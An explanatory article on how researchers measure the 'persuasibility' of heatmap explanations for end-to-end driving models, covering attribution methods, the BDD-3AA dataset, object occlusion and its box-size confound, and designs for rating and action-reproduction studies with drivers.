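# Explanation persuasibility: do people agree with a driving model about which input features matter?

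## What persuasibility means

Persuasibility is the degree to which people understand and accept an explanation of what a machine-learning model did. The term comes from explainable AI, the field that develops methods for showing how models arrive at their outputs. Researchers who study automated driving use it more narrowly to mean how far people agree with an explanation about which parts of a road scene mattered to a driving model. Persuasibility is separate from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on.

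*More Persuasive Explanation Method for End-to-End Driving Models* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2023) uses a city street scene to introduce a driving task set up at Nagoya University. A double solid yellow line runs along the left of the car's lane, and there is free space ahead and to the right. A driving model receives the camera image, and the correct outputs are that accelerating and steering right are possible but steering left is not. Suppose an explanation method colours the image by how much each part mattered to the output "steering left is not possible", and the yellow line comes out red, for high importance, while the buildings and sky stay purple. Persuasibility concerns whether a driver would also have picked out the yellow line, which is a separate question from whether the model's output really depended on it.

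A driver can look at the road and say whether the line matters, but can't tell from the coloured image whether it affected the model's output. The network might have learned to use something else in the frame to rule out steering left, and the explanation method might have missed this. Finding out requires an experiment on the model, such as covering the line and checking whether the output changes.

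### Driving models, attributions and heatmaps

The model in the example is an end-to-end driving model, a neural network that maps sensor input directly to driving actions. The survey *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls such systems monolithic, in contrast to modular systems, which use separate parts to perceive the surroundings, plan and control the car. On the yellow-line street, the perception part of a modular system would output something like "double solid line, left", the planning part would rule out steering left, and an engineer could read both results. An end-to-end network takes in pixels and outputs the three answers with no readable stage in between.

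Zhang and colleagues explain why researchers accept this. A modular system relies on hand-chosen intermediate descriptions of the road, which may not suit the task, and a mistake in one module carries over into the next. They say end-to-end models predict driving actions more accurately, but people need an explanation method to find out why the model ruled out steering left.

The most common kind of explanation for these models is an attribution, which scores each element of the input by its importance to the output. If the input is a list of *d* elements, *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*_d), the attribution is usually a list of the same length, *e* = (*e*₁, …, *e*_d), in which *e*_j is the score of *x*_j. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) define attributions this way in *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, and note that scores can be negative. The elements may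 be pixels, and a 1280 by 720 camera frame has 921,600 of them. They may also be whole objects, which makes the list short. For example, the yellow line might score 0.7, a car far ahead 0.2 and a traffic light 0.1.

A heatmap is an attribution drawn over the image, with warmer colours for higher scores. Zhang and colleagues favour heatmaps for driving because people can take them in within seconds, whereas an explanation by example, which presents similar cases from the training data, takes longer. Heatmaps are still used on newer models, as in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025), which presents maps of the image regions behind its model's decisions about other road users.

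Valeo's *Explaining self-driving cars* (2025), a set of slides from the French car-parts supplier, introduces attribution with the question "Where does the model look?" This wording is convenient but imprecise, because a network processes every pixel it receives. An attribution estimates which of those pixels the output depended on. According to the slides, attribution maps need interpretation and are not always faithful to the model.

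The driving studies also rely on a standard score, macro F1. An F1 score measures how well a set of yes-or-no answers matches a reference set. It combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the true "yes" cases that the answers caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three driving actions. To see why averaging helps, suppose that in 100 scenes, accelerating is possible 90 times and steering left and steering right are possible 10 times each. A model that always answers "accelerate yes, left no, right no" gets 90 percent of its answers right without using the image. Its F1 is 0.95 for accelerating but counts as 0 for each steering action, because it never predicts that steering is possible. Its macro F1 is therefore 0.32.

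Zhang and colleagues chose macro F1 because their data are similarly imbalanced, with accelerating mostly possible and steering mostly not. They use it to measure the accuracy of driving models and, in one of their tests of persuasibility, the match between two sets of human answers. Interpreting a macro F1 score in this literature therefore requires knowing which two sets of answers it compares.

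### Three properties of an explanation

The driving studies took the term persuasibility from Yang, Du and Hu's *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019). They pointed out that researchers can evaluate a classifier by comparing its outputs with the correct labels, but rarely have a list of correct explanations to compare with, and that different users want different things from an explanation. One of their examples is self-driving cars, where an engineer concerned with safety may value a sophisticated explanation, while a driver prefers a concise one because a complex one takes too long to use on the road. Yang, Du and Hu proposed judging explanations on generalizability, fidelity and persuasibility.

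Generalizability is how well the knowledge in an explanation holds up on new cases. If someone trains a small decision tree to imitate a large network as an explanation of it, they can run the tree on new data and count how often it is right. It is much less clear how to test a heatmap for generalizability, because a heatmap describes a single image and makes no predictions of its own. Yang and colleagues list this as an open problem.

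Yang and colleagues define fidelity as the degree to which an explanation is faithful to the system it explains. The usual way to check a heatmap's fidelity is to cover the regions it marks as important and measure how much the model's output changes. A larger change means higher fidelity. Yang and colleagues hold that no explanation produced after the fact for a single case is fully faithful.

The formal definition of persuasibility is an explanation's "usefulness degree to human users", which serves as a measure of subjective satisfaction or comprehensibility. In ordinary English, a persuasible person is one who is open to persuasion, but here the word describes the explanation. Yang and colleagues also describe persuasibility as how people comprehend and respond to an explanation, and they expect a good explanation to bring quick responses. The term therefore covers several outcomes that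 need separate measurements. A driver may find a heatmap satisfying without understanding it, or understand it without making better decisions. The studies they review measure satisfaction, trust, response time, the accuracy of people's decisions and the joint performance of human and machine, among other things.

They add that persuasibility should be discussed only under the same setting of users and tasks. Suppose engineers debugging a model give one kind of heatmap an average of 4 out of 5, and passengers give another kind a 3. These scores do not show that the engineers' heatmap is more persuasive, because the two groups wanted different things from a heatmap. The same applies to scores from separate studies with different participants and instructions.

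Yang and colleagues arrange the properties in levels, with generalizability at the bottom, fidelity above it and persuasibility at the top. Developers would care more about the lower levels, and end users about persuasibility. An evaluator could then combine the scores, for instance in a weighted sum. But a weighted sum lets high persuasibility make up for low fidelity, which conflicts with the levels if an explanation has to be reliable before its effect on users is worth having.

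Yang and colleagues warn that pursuing user satisfaction too far could lead to explanations that "persuade users, instead of actually interpreting systems". The explanations people prefer may not fully represent how the system works, and they cite evidence that users' satisfaction depends largely on response time and has no clear relation to accuracy. They also consider it unethical to manipulate an explanation to suit its audience. In driving, for example, a method that always coloured the nearest car red would probably please many drivers, regardless of what the model had computed.

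### From usefulness to agreement

Zhang and colleagues focused on persuasibility in their 2023 work, but used the term in two ways. They first describe it much as it was defined in 2019, as the extent to which people understand an explanation. When they measure it, their "central idea" is to find out whether people judge the importance of input features the same way the driving model does. In two 2024 papers, *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* and *Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models via Simplified Objectification Constraints*, Zhang, Deguchi and others in the group define persuasibility as how well people "understand and agree with" the explanations.

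Yang and colleagues had already allowed persuasibility to be measured by agreement with human annotations in tasks where nobody disputes the right answer. To evaluate a heatmap for the label "husky", a researcher can draw a box around the dog and compute the intersection over union. This is the area shared by the box and the highlighted region, divided by the total area they cover. If the two are the same size and half of each overlaps the other, the score is one third. The method works because any group of annotators would draw much the same box. For complicated tasks, where annotations differ between groups of users, Yang and colleagues pointed to studies with human participants instead.

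In the same scene, one driver can watch the gap on the right and another the car in front without either being wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore still measured agreement, but they did so by having participants rate heatmaps and take a test with partly covered images.

Here, "the model's judgement" means the importance scores that an explanation method computed and participants saw, since a network does not itself report which features matter. *Comprehensive Evaluation* (Zhang et al.) treats these scores as if they were the model's own judgement, which is right only as far as they are faithful to the model. Strictly, the experiments compare people's judgements with the explanation. The same paper describes a process in which the model yields an explanation and people then try to understand it. Fidelity concerns the first step and persuasibility the second.

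Defining persuasibility narrowly, as agreement about which features matter, makes it measurable with modest resources. Usefulness depends on what a user is trying to do, so a researcher has to invent a task to measure it. Agreement can be scored for each image, and researchers can average the scores and compare two explanation methods on the same participants. The measure suits driving especially well because licensed drivers already have views on what matters on a road and can express them without knowing about neural networks.

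A persuasibility score does not measure whether people understand the model, because participants are asked only which features of the road matter. A participant may approve of a heatmap that is red over the car in front and still have no idea what the model would do if that car pulled away. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a procedure that could test understanding, called forward simulation, in which people are given the image and the explanation and asked to predict the model's output.

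A measure of agreement also leaves out usefulness, and can give a useful explanation a low score. In the yellow-line street example, the heatmap might be red over a shop sign and purple over the line. Any driver would easily see which part of the image the heatmap marks as important, and would disagree. But if the heatmap is faithful, it helps an engineer by showing that the model learned the wrong cue. Under the 2019 definition, with engineers as the users, this heatmap could have high persuasibility even though it scores near the bottom on agreement. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that doctors should not casually discard an explanation that conflicts with their knowledge, since it may point to something worth researching.

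A manufacturer that wants to know whether passengers will accept the heatmaps on an in-car display can probably tolerate the loss, but a safety engineer looking for faults in the model cannot.

### Plausibility and coherence

Outside the driving studies, an explanation's agreement with human reasoning is more often called plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg, who write about language processing, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. These definitions apply equally to driving. The two note that the terms are not yet standardised and that some authors write "persuasiveness" where they write plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution (2020)* adds that a plausible explanation convinces people regardless of whether the model was correct or whether the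 explanation is faithful. It also calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, which is close to the 2019 warning about persuading users.

Plausibility itself can mean two things. A person may find a heatmap convincing after seeing it, or may mark the important features beforehand and choose the same ones the heatmap highlights. The second is harder to achieve, because seeing a heatmap can lead people to reasons they would not have thought of alone.

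Coherence, a term related to persuasibility, is the fit between an explanation and what the user already knows and expects. It is one of twelve properties of explanation quality, called Co-12, that Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. Another of the twelve, correctness, corresponds to faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues also examined how more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method had evaluated it. One in three relied exclusively on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that were informally judged plausible, often by the people who had built the method. One in five ran an evaluation with users.

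The review by Dembinsky and colleagues, published in a journal in January 2026, is a good guide to current usage. It sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and assigns these to seven properties. Parsimony (the explanation is concise) and plausibility (it aligns with human expectations) concern how people take in an explanation. The technical properties are fidelity, coverage, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Continuity means that similar cases get similar explanations, and consistency means that repeated runs on the same case give the same explanation.

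Persuasibility is not among the seven and appears in the review only as an entry for the 2019 survey. Dembinsky and colleagues place coherence under plausibility. The narrower persuasibility of the driving studies also fits under plausibility, since one of Dembinsky and colleagues' descriptions of plausibility is "The model focuses on what a human would focus on". The original definition, which centres on usefulness, has no exact counterpart among the seven.

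Dembinsky and colleagues' catalogue covers only metrics that a computer can calculate without a study, such as the overlap between a heatmap and stored human annotations, so it excludes ratings and tests with drivers. They accept that automatic plausibility scores are proxies and cannot replace asking people whether an explanation helps them. They also set priorities more firmly than the 2019 survey does, and consider fidelity the foundation of the whole evaluation because without it an explanation could be completely arbitrary. Plausibility ranks below the main technical properties because it makes an explanation easier to understand but does not assess whether it is reliable.

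Papers that use the same term may measure different things. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, takes its evaluation criteria, including coherence, from Nauta and colleagues, but it assesses coherence by comparing different explanation methods with each other, without human participants. A high score means that the methods marked similar features, which doesn't show whether people would agree with them.

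## Choosing the driving task and producing the explanation

Researchers have to decide what the driving model outputs before they can produce a heatmap, because an attribution always concerns a particular output. If the model outputs a steering angle, the heatmap marks what mattered to the angle, and if it outputs whether steering left is possible, the heatmap marks what mattered to that answer. The choice also affects whether the people judging the heatmap have a fair question to answer.

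Many driving datasets record what one driver did and treat that action as the only correct one. On the street with the double yellow line, a driver could accelerate or steer right. If the recorded driver kept straight on, a model trained on that recording learns that steering right was wrong. A near-identical recording in which another driver steered right teaches it the opposite. Zhang and colleagues worry that such data confuse the model. The data also undermine the explanation, because the driver may have gone straight on to reach a destination that the image doesn't show. A participant who rejects the heatmap might then be objecting to the model, the explanation method or a label that made no sense.

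### The BDD-3AA dataset

Zhang and colleagues therefore made their own dataset, BDD-3AA, where "3AA" stands for "three available actions". Each label states whether accelerating, steering left and steering right are available. The yellow-line street gets [1, 0, 1] because only steering left is unavailable. Two drivers who would do different things there can still agree on this label.

The images come from BDD-100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos. In some videos, annotators had drawn boxes around the moving objects in every frame and marked lanes, traffic lights and other fixed objects in one key frame per video. A BDD-3AA clip consists of that key frame and the frame before it, which lets a model detect motion. Zhang and colleagues kept only city streets and residential areas, because they wanted complex scenes, and hand-picked videos in which the camera sat in the middle of the car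 and pointed straight ahead. This left 500 clips, of which they used 300 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. They repeated the training five times on different splits.

Zhang and colleagues report in *Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models* that accelerating is available in 450 of the 500 clips, steering left in 175 and steering right in 205. A baseline model that ignored the image and called all three actions available in every clip would have an F1 of 0.95 for accelerating, 0.52 for steering left and 0.58 for steering right, giving a macro F1 of 0.68. In *CROCODILE*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) plot accuracies of roughly 0.65 to 0.72 for a range of models trained on BDD-3AA. Some of these models may be hardly better than a constant answer, in which case it is unclear how much there is to explain about them.

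Before BDD-3AA, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) had labelled BDD images with actions a driver could take, in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their dataset, BDD-OIA, has four actions (moving forward, stopping or slowing down, turning left and turning right) and 21 explanations, which are short reasons such as a red traffic light or a solid line on the left. BDD-OIA is much larger than BDD-3AA. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) uses 22,924 of its images across training, validation and testing.

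The BDD-3AA task limits the conclusions we can draw from it in two ways. First, the model reports which actions are available but does not drive a car. Zhang and colleagues chose a classification task partly because it makes explanations easier to evaluate. Second, they chose a task that a model can solve using only lanes and other road objects. This gives object-based explanations an advantage they might not have in a task where the road surface or the weather matters.

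### Scoring pixels

Zhang and colleagues explained three networks, each of which takes two frames and outputs three numbers, one for each action. Two of them, LRCN-18 and LRCN-50, run each frame through a convolutional network, which filters an image in successive layers, and then use a recurrent network to combine the frames in order. The third, 3D-CNN, filters the two frames together. Their 2023 study produced pixel-level explanations with one method, Grad-CAM. *Comprehensive Evaluation* added gradient saliency and integrated gradients.

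Gradient saliency is the simplest of these. It scores a pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly:

*e*_j = |∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*_j|

Here *f* is one of the model's outputs, and a single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the pixels. The weakness is that the slope describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the output "steering left is not possible" depends on how visible the yellow line is, on a scale from 0 (invisible) to 1 (as photographed). The output rises steadily with visibility until it reaches its maximum of 1 when the line is half visible, then stays there. At full visibility the slope is zero, so saliency assigns the line no importance, even though the output would fall sharply without it.

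Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image *x̄*, often plain black, and adding up the slopes along a straight path to the real image:

*e*_j = (*x*_j − *x̄*_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x̄* + *t*(*x* − *x̄*)) / ∂*x*_j d*t*

For the yellow line, the slope is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 1 and the line gets a score of 1, which equals the change in the output between the baseline and the photograph. The scores always add up to that change, apart from small errors in computing the integral. They also depend a good deal on the baseline. With a black baseline, a perfectly black pixel always scores zero because *x*_j − *x̄*_j is zero, which is a problem if the object that matters is a black car.

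Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of on the pixels. That layer holds a stack of coarse maps, *A*¹, *A*² and so on, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight *w*_k, the average slope of the output with respect to that map's values, and then adds up the weighted maps and drops anything negative:

heatmap = max(0, Σ_k *w*_k *A*^k)

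The last layer of ResNet-18 (the convolutional part of LRCN-18) represents a 1280 by 720 frame as a grid of 40 by 23 cells. Enlarging this grid to the size of the frame produces smooth blobs that spill over the edges of objects. A blob may cover half a car and some of the pavement beside it, so a driver has to guess which one it refers to.

LIME, another method in these studies, needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of an input by switching features off, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the results. The simple model's coefficients serve as importance scores. For images, the features are patches of pixels. Zhang and colleagues say LIME therefore can't be used for driving models that take consecutive frames, because it is hard to follow a patch of pixels from one frame to the next. This seems too strong,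 since consecutive frames differ little and one could cover the same patch in both. But a fixed patch may cover a car in one frame and partly miss it in the next, whereas BDD-100K supplies a box for the car in both.

### Covering objects

Zhang and colleagues produced their object-level explanations by occlusion. They adapted a technique that Zeiler and Fergus had published in 2014, in which a grey patch slides across an image and the change in the model's output shows how important each position is. Zhang and colleagues put the patch over an object's bounding box instead. The procedure has four steps:

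1. Cover the box of object *O* with grey pixels.
2. Run the model on the original image to get *f*(*x*).
3. Run it on the covered image to get *f*(*x*_O).
4. Take the size of the change as the object's importance: *g*(*O*) = |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*_O)|.

They repeat this for every object and colour each box by its score. The formula treats *f* as a single number, but the model has three outputs, so applying it requires a rule for combining three changes into one score. The rule can alter the ranking. Here are some invented outputs for the yellow-line street:

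| Object covered | Accelerate | Steer left | Steer right | Sum of changes | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Yellow line | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Car ahead | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Traffic light | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The car ahead is the most important object if the score is the sum of the three changes, but the yellow line is the most important by a wide margin if the score is the largest single change. A researcher could also explain one action at a time. For steering left, the line then scores 0.45 and the traffic light scores zero. This is probably the fairest option for participants, who would otherwise see a red box without knowing which action it explains. Researchers must make the same choice for Grad-CAM, and a comparison between the two methods is fair only if both explain the same output.

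Taking the size of the change also discards its direction. Covering the yellow line raised the predicted availability of steering left, so the line had counted against that action. Covering the green traffic light lowered the predicted availability of accelerating, so the light had counted in favour of it. Both features still get positive scores and appear in warm colours.

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out another weakness of covering one object at a time, which is that a region's importance may depend on which other regions are present. Suppose two cars block the lane on the right. If only one is covered, the other still blocks the lane, so the output barely changes and both cars score close to zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging an object's effect over all the combinations of other objects that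 could be present, which splits the effect equally between the two cars. But 10 objects have 1,024 combinations and 20 have more than a million, so in practice researchers test only a sample.

### Why objects, and the problem of box size

The argument for scoring objects is mostly about how people pay attention. Zhang and colleagues cite cognitive science research suggesting that human attention is organised around objects. A driver who has to brake expects the explanation to be a vehicle, not an ill-defined area of the image. Zhang and colleagues also complain that pixel-level heatmaps mark large regions unrelated to driving.

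The model may use those regions even if they are irrelevant to driving. An object-level heatmap scores only the objects on its list, and in *Comprehensive Evaluation* Zhang and colleagues report that covering all the objects in an image hides at most about 60 percent of it. The rest gets no score, even if the model used it. If the model had learned to react to a shop sign, the heatmap would omit the sign and so look more sensible to a driver. Zhang and colleagues plan to add fences, trees and bins to the list, which would help a little.

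The main confound is the size of the boxes. A nearby car of 400 by 300 pixels takes up 13 percent of the frame, while a traffic light of 20 by 50 pixels takes up 0.1 percent. Covering 13 percent of an image with grey is likely to change a network's output whatever the grey hides. Large boxes also tend to belong to nearby objects, which people tend to call important. So a model that reacts only to the amount of grey in the picture could still yield heatmaps that drivers find convincing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the method produces larger changes for larger masks regardless of the kind of object.

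A direct control would be to cover an equally large piece of empty road and measure how much the output changes. Zhang and colleagues instead checked this by training new models whose input is a list of 168 zeros and ones describing the objects in the scene, with no image. Each kind of obstacle, such as a car or a pedestrian, has 24 entries, for two sizes (near or far), three positions (left, front or right) and four directions of motion. There are five kinds of obstacle, two kinds of traffic light with 6 entries each and four kinds of lane line with 9 each, for a total of 24 × 5 + 6 × 2 + 9 × 4 = 168. A one in the entry for "car, near, in front, moving left" means that the scene contains at least one such car.

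They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network on these lists and explained the models with LIME, which works here because the features are already objects, and which needs no grey boxes. Participants found the resulting heatmaps about as persuasive as the occlusion heatmaps, or slightly more so.

This is decent evidence that people like object-level explanations even without occlusion. It is weaker as a check on the confound, for two reasons. First, the list still contains size, as near or far, so a model trained on it can still favour close objects. Second, these are different models, which predicted the available actions less accurately than the image-based ones. Their heatmaps cannot show how much of the importance that occlusion gave to a large car in LRCN-18 came from the car and how much from the grey covering it. In the later *CROCODILE*, Zhang and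 colleagues explicitly assume that the biggest object in each image is the one most related to driving, and they train their network to preserve its features.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, tackled the grey box itself. They took 210 front-camera frames from nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, and used an image-editing model to remove one object at a time and fill the gap with plausible background. This gave them 3,062 pairs of images, in which the edited picture still looks like a street. The model under test was Alpamayo 1, which plans a trajectory, meaning a series of future positions for the car. Since it produces several random trajectories for each input, they averaged these and measured how far the average moved, in metres, when an object disappeared:

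AD = (1/*T*) Σ_t ‖*p*′_t − *p*_t‖

where *p*_t and *p*′_t are the average planned positions at step *t* before and after the removal, and *T* is the number of steps.

Larger objects still mattered more. The correlation between an object's area and its effect was modest, at 0.25, but the most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, against 13,932 for the second and fewer than 5,000 for those ranked below fifth. The size effect is therefore not caused purely by grey boxes, although the editing model also has more room for mistakes when it fills a bigger gap. Traffic lights are an exception, because they are small but removing one moved the trajectory more on average than removing a car or a person. This is evidence against treating the biggest object as the most important.

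The instability of the rankings is a bigger problem for persuasibility studies. Panda and colleagues ran the model three times with different random seeds, and only 39.7 percent of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. Because the rankings changed between runs, a participant who approves of the heatmap from one run might have rejected the heatmap from the next, for the same model and the same street. The set-up may have made the rankings less stable, because the researchers blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, which is not how it normally works.

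### Explaining trajectories

Zhang and colleagues' models answer three yes-or-no questions, but many recent driving models plan a trajectory from several cameras. The older pixel-level methods still work on these newer models. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the planned trajectories of two versions of a driving model and produces heatmaps for seven camera views. Its developers found that both versions relied on broadly similar objects and that one gave less weight to sky, buildings and vegetation. They judged this by looking at examples, which is anecdotal evidence of the kind Nauta and colleagues often found in their survey.

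A trajectory has no single score for an attribution method to explain, so Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, used the distance between trajectories instead. They divide the images from six cameras into small regions of similar colour and look for a set of regions *S* that does well on two measures. Sufficiency is high if the planned trajectory stays close to the original when the model sees only *S*. Necessity is high if the trajectory moves far away when the model sees everything except *S*. With *ŷ* for the original trajectory, the combined score is

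*F*(*S*) = −λ₁ ‖*ŷ*(only *S*) − *ŷ*‖ + λ₂ ‖*ŷ*(without *S*) − *ŷ*‖

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each measure. The search adds regions one at a time, always choosing the one that raises *F* most, and the amount it adds becomes its importance.

This works better for the two cars blocking the right-hand lane. Either car alone may be enough to keep the trajectory unchanged, so the first one chosen gets credit for sufficiency. The other gets credit for necessity because both must be removed to free the lane. But the regions are patches of colour rather than objects, so a driver still has to work out which object each patch belongs to.

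Yang, Liu and colleagues used their heatmaps to predict errors rather than asking people about them, reasoning that a planner that relies on one small region or a single camera is fragile. Using three statistics that describe how concentrated the importance was, they separated plans that led to a collision from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple facts about the scene, such as the number of visible objects, reached only 0.55 to 0.64.

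### Naming what the region contains

A heatmap shows where something important is, but the viewer has to decide what it is. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) similarly criticizes saliency methods for driving for locating the model's focus in the image without explaining what the model has learned to represent. If a warm patch covers a traffic light and the building behind it, two drivers could approve of it for different reasons.

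Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, tried to name the parts of a scene that matter to a driving model. They trained an image generator called BlobGAN on BDD-100K, without labels. It represents a street as a set of ellipses, or blobs, each of which has a position, size, shape and appearance and tends to correspond to one kind of thing. They then named the blobs, partly by checking which labelled parts of an image changed along with each blob and partly by hand. Because the generator is differentiable, they can trace importance from an output back through the driving model to the pixels and then to the blobs. The explanation is a heatmap beside a bar chart, which might show the shares of importance assigned to the road, the left kerb and the car in front.

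They also changed the path used by integrated gradients. The usual straight path changes all pixels at the same rate, which produces unnatural, half-faded images of streets and tends to give importance to irrelevant regions. Their method, SIAS, switches a few pixels at a time directly from their baseline values to their real ones. It starts with pixels that have the least effect on the output and lie outside or at the edge of a blob, so each object appears gradually from its edges inwards.

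In one scene the driving model chose to go forward, and the explanation attributed this to a traffic light that was actually a green reflection on a building. To test whether the model mistakes such features for traffic lights, Shi and colleagues added red circles to the front view of other images, and 27.6 percent of the model's decisions across the validation set became wrong. The blobs at the red circles also corresponded to traffic lights. A list of annotated objects would not have included the reflection, because annotators don't label reflections.

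Their user study is less informative about persuasibility than it appears. Fifty people ranked attribution methods by how well each located the elements behind a decision, and they preferred SIAS. But the researchers had picked those elements with the older saliency method and told participants what they were. Participants were therefore comparing one attribution with another, and their own views of what mattered on the road had little influence on the rankings. The generator also has limits: it took about 20 days to train on two high-end graphics cards, and the researchers don't know how well it works on streets unlike those in BDD-100K.

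In a later paper, *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, the same group (Shi, Li and colleagues) point out that methods designed for image classifiers look for a baseline that brings the output's score down to zero. A driving model with only three or four possible decisions switches to a different decision much sooner, once the score falls below average. For a three-way lane-change model, they therefore search for a nearby baseline that scores 0.3, just under one third. The method works both on the lane-change model, whose inputs are speeds and distances, and on a model that uses camera images. Explaining a single image takes 28.64 seconds on a fast desktop computer, or about 0.9 seconds per image in batches of 32. That is fast enough to prepare heatmaps for a study, but too slow to tell a passenger immediately why the car has just braked.

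## Measuring agreement with human judgement

To measure agreement, researchers compare heatmaps with human judgements. Participants can judge a heatmap, try to choose driving actions from the parts it marks as important, or mark the important objects themselves before they see any explanation. Some researchers compute a substitute for human judgements instead. These measures are all called persuasibility or plausibility, but a heatmap can do well on one and badly on another.

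### Rating heatmaps

In their 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues showed participants a two-frame clip with a heatmap and asked them to rate the heatmap from 1 ("hard to trust") to 5 ("easy to trust"). Each explanation method's score is its average rating over participants and scenes. In *CROCODILE*, Zhang and colleagues kept the scale but labelled its ends low and high persuasibility.

Ratings have the advantage of being direct, because participants react to the heatmap as a passenger would see it, with its colours, blobs or boxes. Participants can also rate pixel-level and object-level heatmaps on the same scale without conversion.

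The scale's wording is a problem because its labels concern trust, while Zhang and colleagues want to measure agreement about which features matter. A participant may give a 2 because the red region covers a tree, because the heatmap looks messy, or because they don't trust automated cars. "Low persuasibility" is hardly better, since few drivers know the technical term. The tutorial participants received may have cleared this up. It would be safer to have them rate a statement such as "the red parts are the ones that matter for whether the car can steer left" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

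Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmaps a participant has already seen easily influence a rating. A tidy heatmap might get a 5 after three blurry ones and a 3 after three equally tidy ones. This makes it hard to compare ratings from different sessions, and if every participant sees the methods in the same order, it also biases the comparison within a session.

People also use the scale unevenly. For *CAVE* (2025), a dataset of photographs that contain something odd, three people rated each oddity on several scales. Its developers warn that raters on such subjective scales may confuse neighbouring grades, such as 4 and 5. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 for severity, and lower agreement on how surprising the oddity was. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

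α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. A persuasibility study can report alpha for its ratings. If alpha is close to zero, the average rating of a single heatmap mostly reflects who happened to rate it.

One alternative is to show people two heatmaps and ask which is better. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did this with maps of where drivers look in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*. Participants watched a clip once without an overlay, then twice more with a different heatmap each time, in random order. They chose the heatmap they thought was closer to where a good driver would look. Across 736 trials, the 32 participants preferred maps recorded in a laboratory to those recorded in a car 71 percent of the time.

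Asking participants to choose between two heatmaps avoids the problem that people may interpret a rating of 4 differently, and randomizing the order cancels out any advantage of being shown first. But the result is only relative, because participants must choose one heatmap even when both are bad. Comparing every pair also takes many more trials. With four explanation methods, each scene needs six comparisons instead of four ratings, and with nine methods it needs 36 instead of nine.

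### Reproducing the driving action

Zhang and colleagues call the rating their subjective method. Their objective method is an action-reproduction test, in which participants see only the parts of the image that the explanation marks as important and say which actions are available. If they choose the same actions as for the whole image, the explanation counts as persuasive. The procedure is as follows:

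1. Cut the image into a grid of 8 by 8 cells and give each cell an importance score.
2. Show only the most important cell, with the rest of the image in grey, and ask whether accelerating, steering left and steering right are available.
3. Add the second, third and fourth most important cells one at a time, asking the same question each time.
4. Show the whole image and ask once more.
5. Compute the macro F1 between the answers for the partial images and those for the whole image.

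Zhang and colleagues tell participants to treat the grey area as empty. The reference answers in step 4 come from participants, not from the dataset or the model.

Step 1 works differently for the two kinds of explanation. For a pixel-level explanation, a cell's score is the sum over its pixels. For an object-level explanation, an object belongs to the cell that contains the centre of its box, and the cell gets the score of its most important object:

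pixel-level: *s*(*c*) = Σ_{*p* in *c*} *e*_p

object-level: *s*(*c*) = max *g*(*O*) over objects *O* whose centre is in *c*

This conversion can affect the result. In a 1280 by 720 frame, each cell measures 160 by 90 pixels. A traffic light of 20 by 50 pixels fits inside one cell, but the central cell of a nearby car of 400 by 300 pixels shows only 12 percent of the car, perhaps a number plate and part of the boot. An object-level explanation uses its next cell for another object. A pixel-level explanation that highlights the whole car may use all four cells on it, so the participant sees the car well but nothing else. The rule also doesn't specify which cell to reveal fourth when a scene has only three objects.

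Treating grey as empty has a larger effect. On the street with the double yellow line, a participant who sees only one cell, showing the line, rules out steering left, assumes that everything else is clear, and gives the same three answers as for the whole image. A heatmap that correctly marked the free space that makes steering right possible would waste a cell, because participants already assume that grey areas are clear. The test therefore suits explanations that mark obstacles and lines. Treating grey as empty also means that a heatmap marking only sky leads people to answer that all three actions are available, which is often right, so the score needs a baseline.

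The test mainly measures whether the revealed parts are sufficient for a person, not whether the person considers them important. A participant who sees one cell containing either of the two cars that block the lane on the right can rule out steering right. An explanation that ignored the second car would therefore do just as well on the test, although most drivers would call both cars important.

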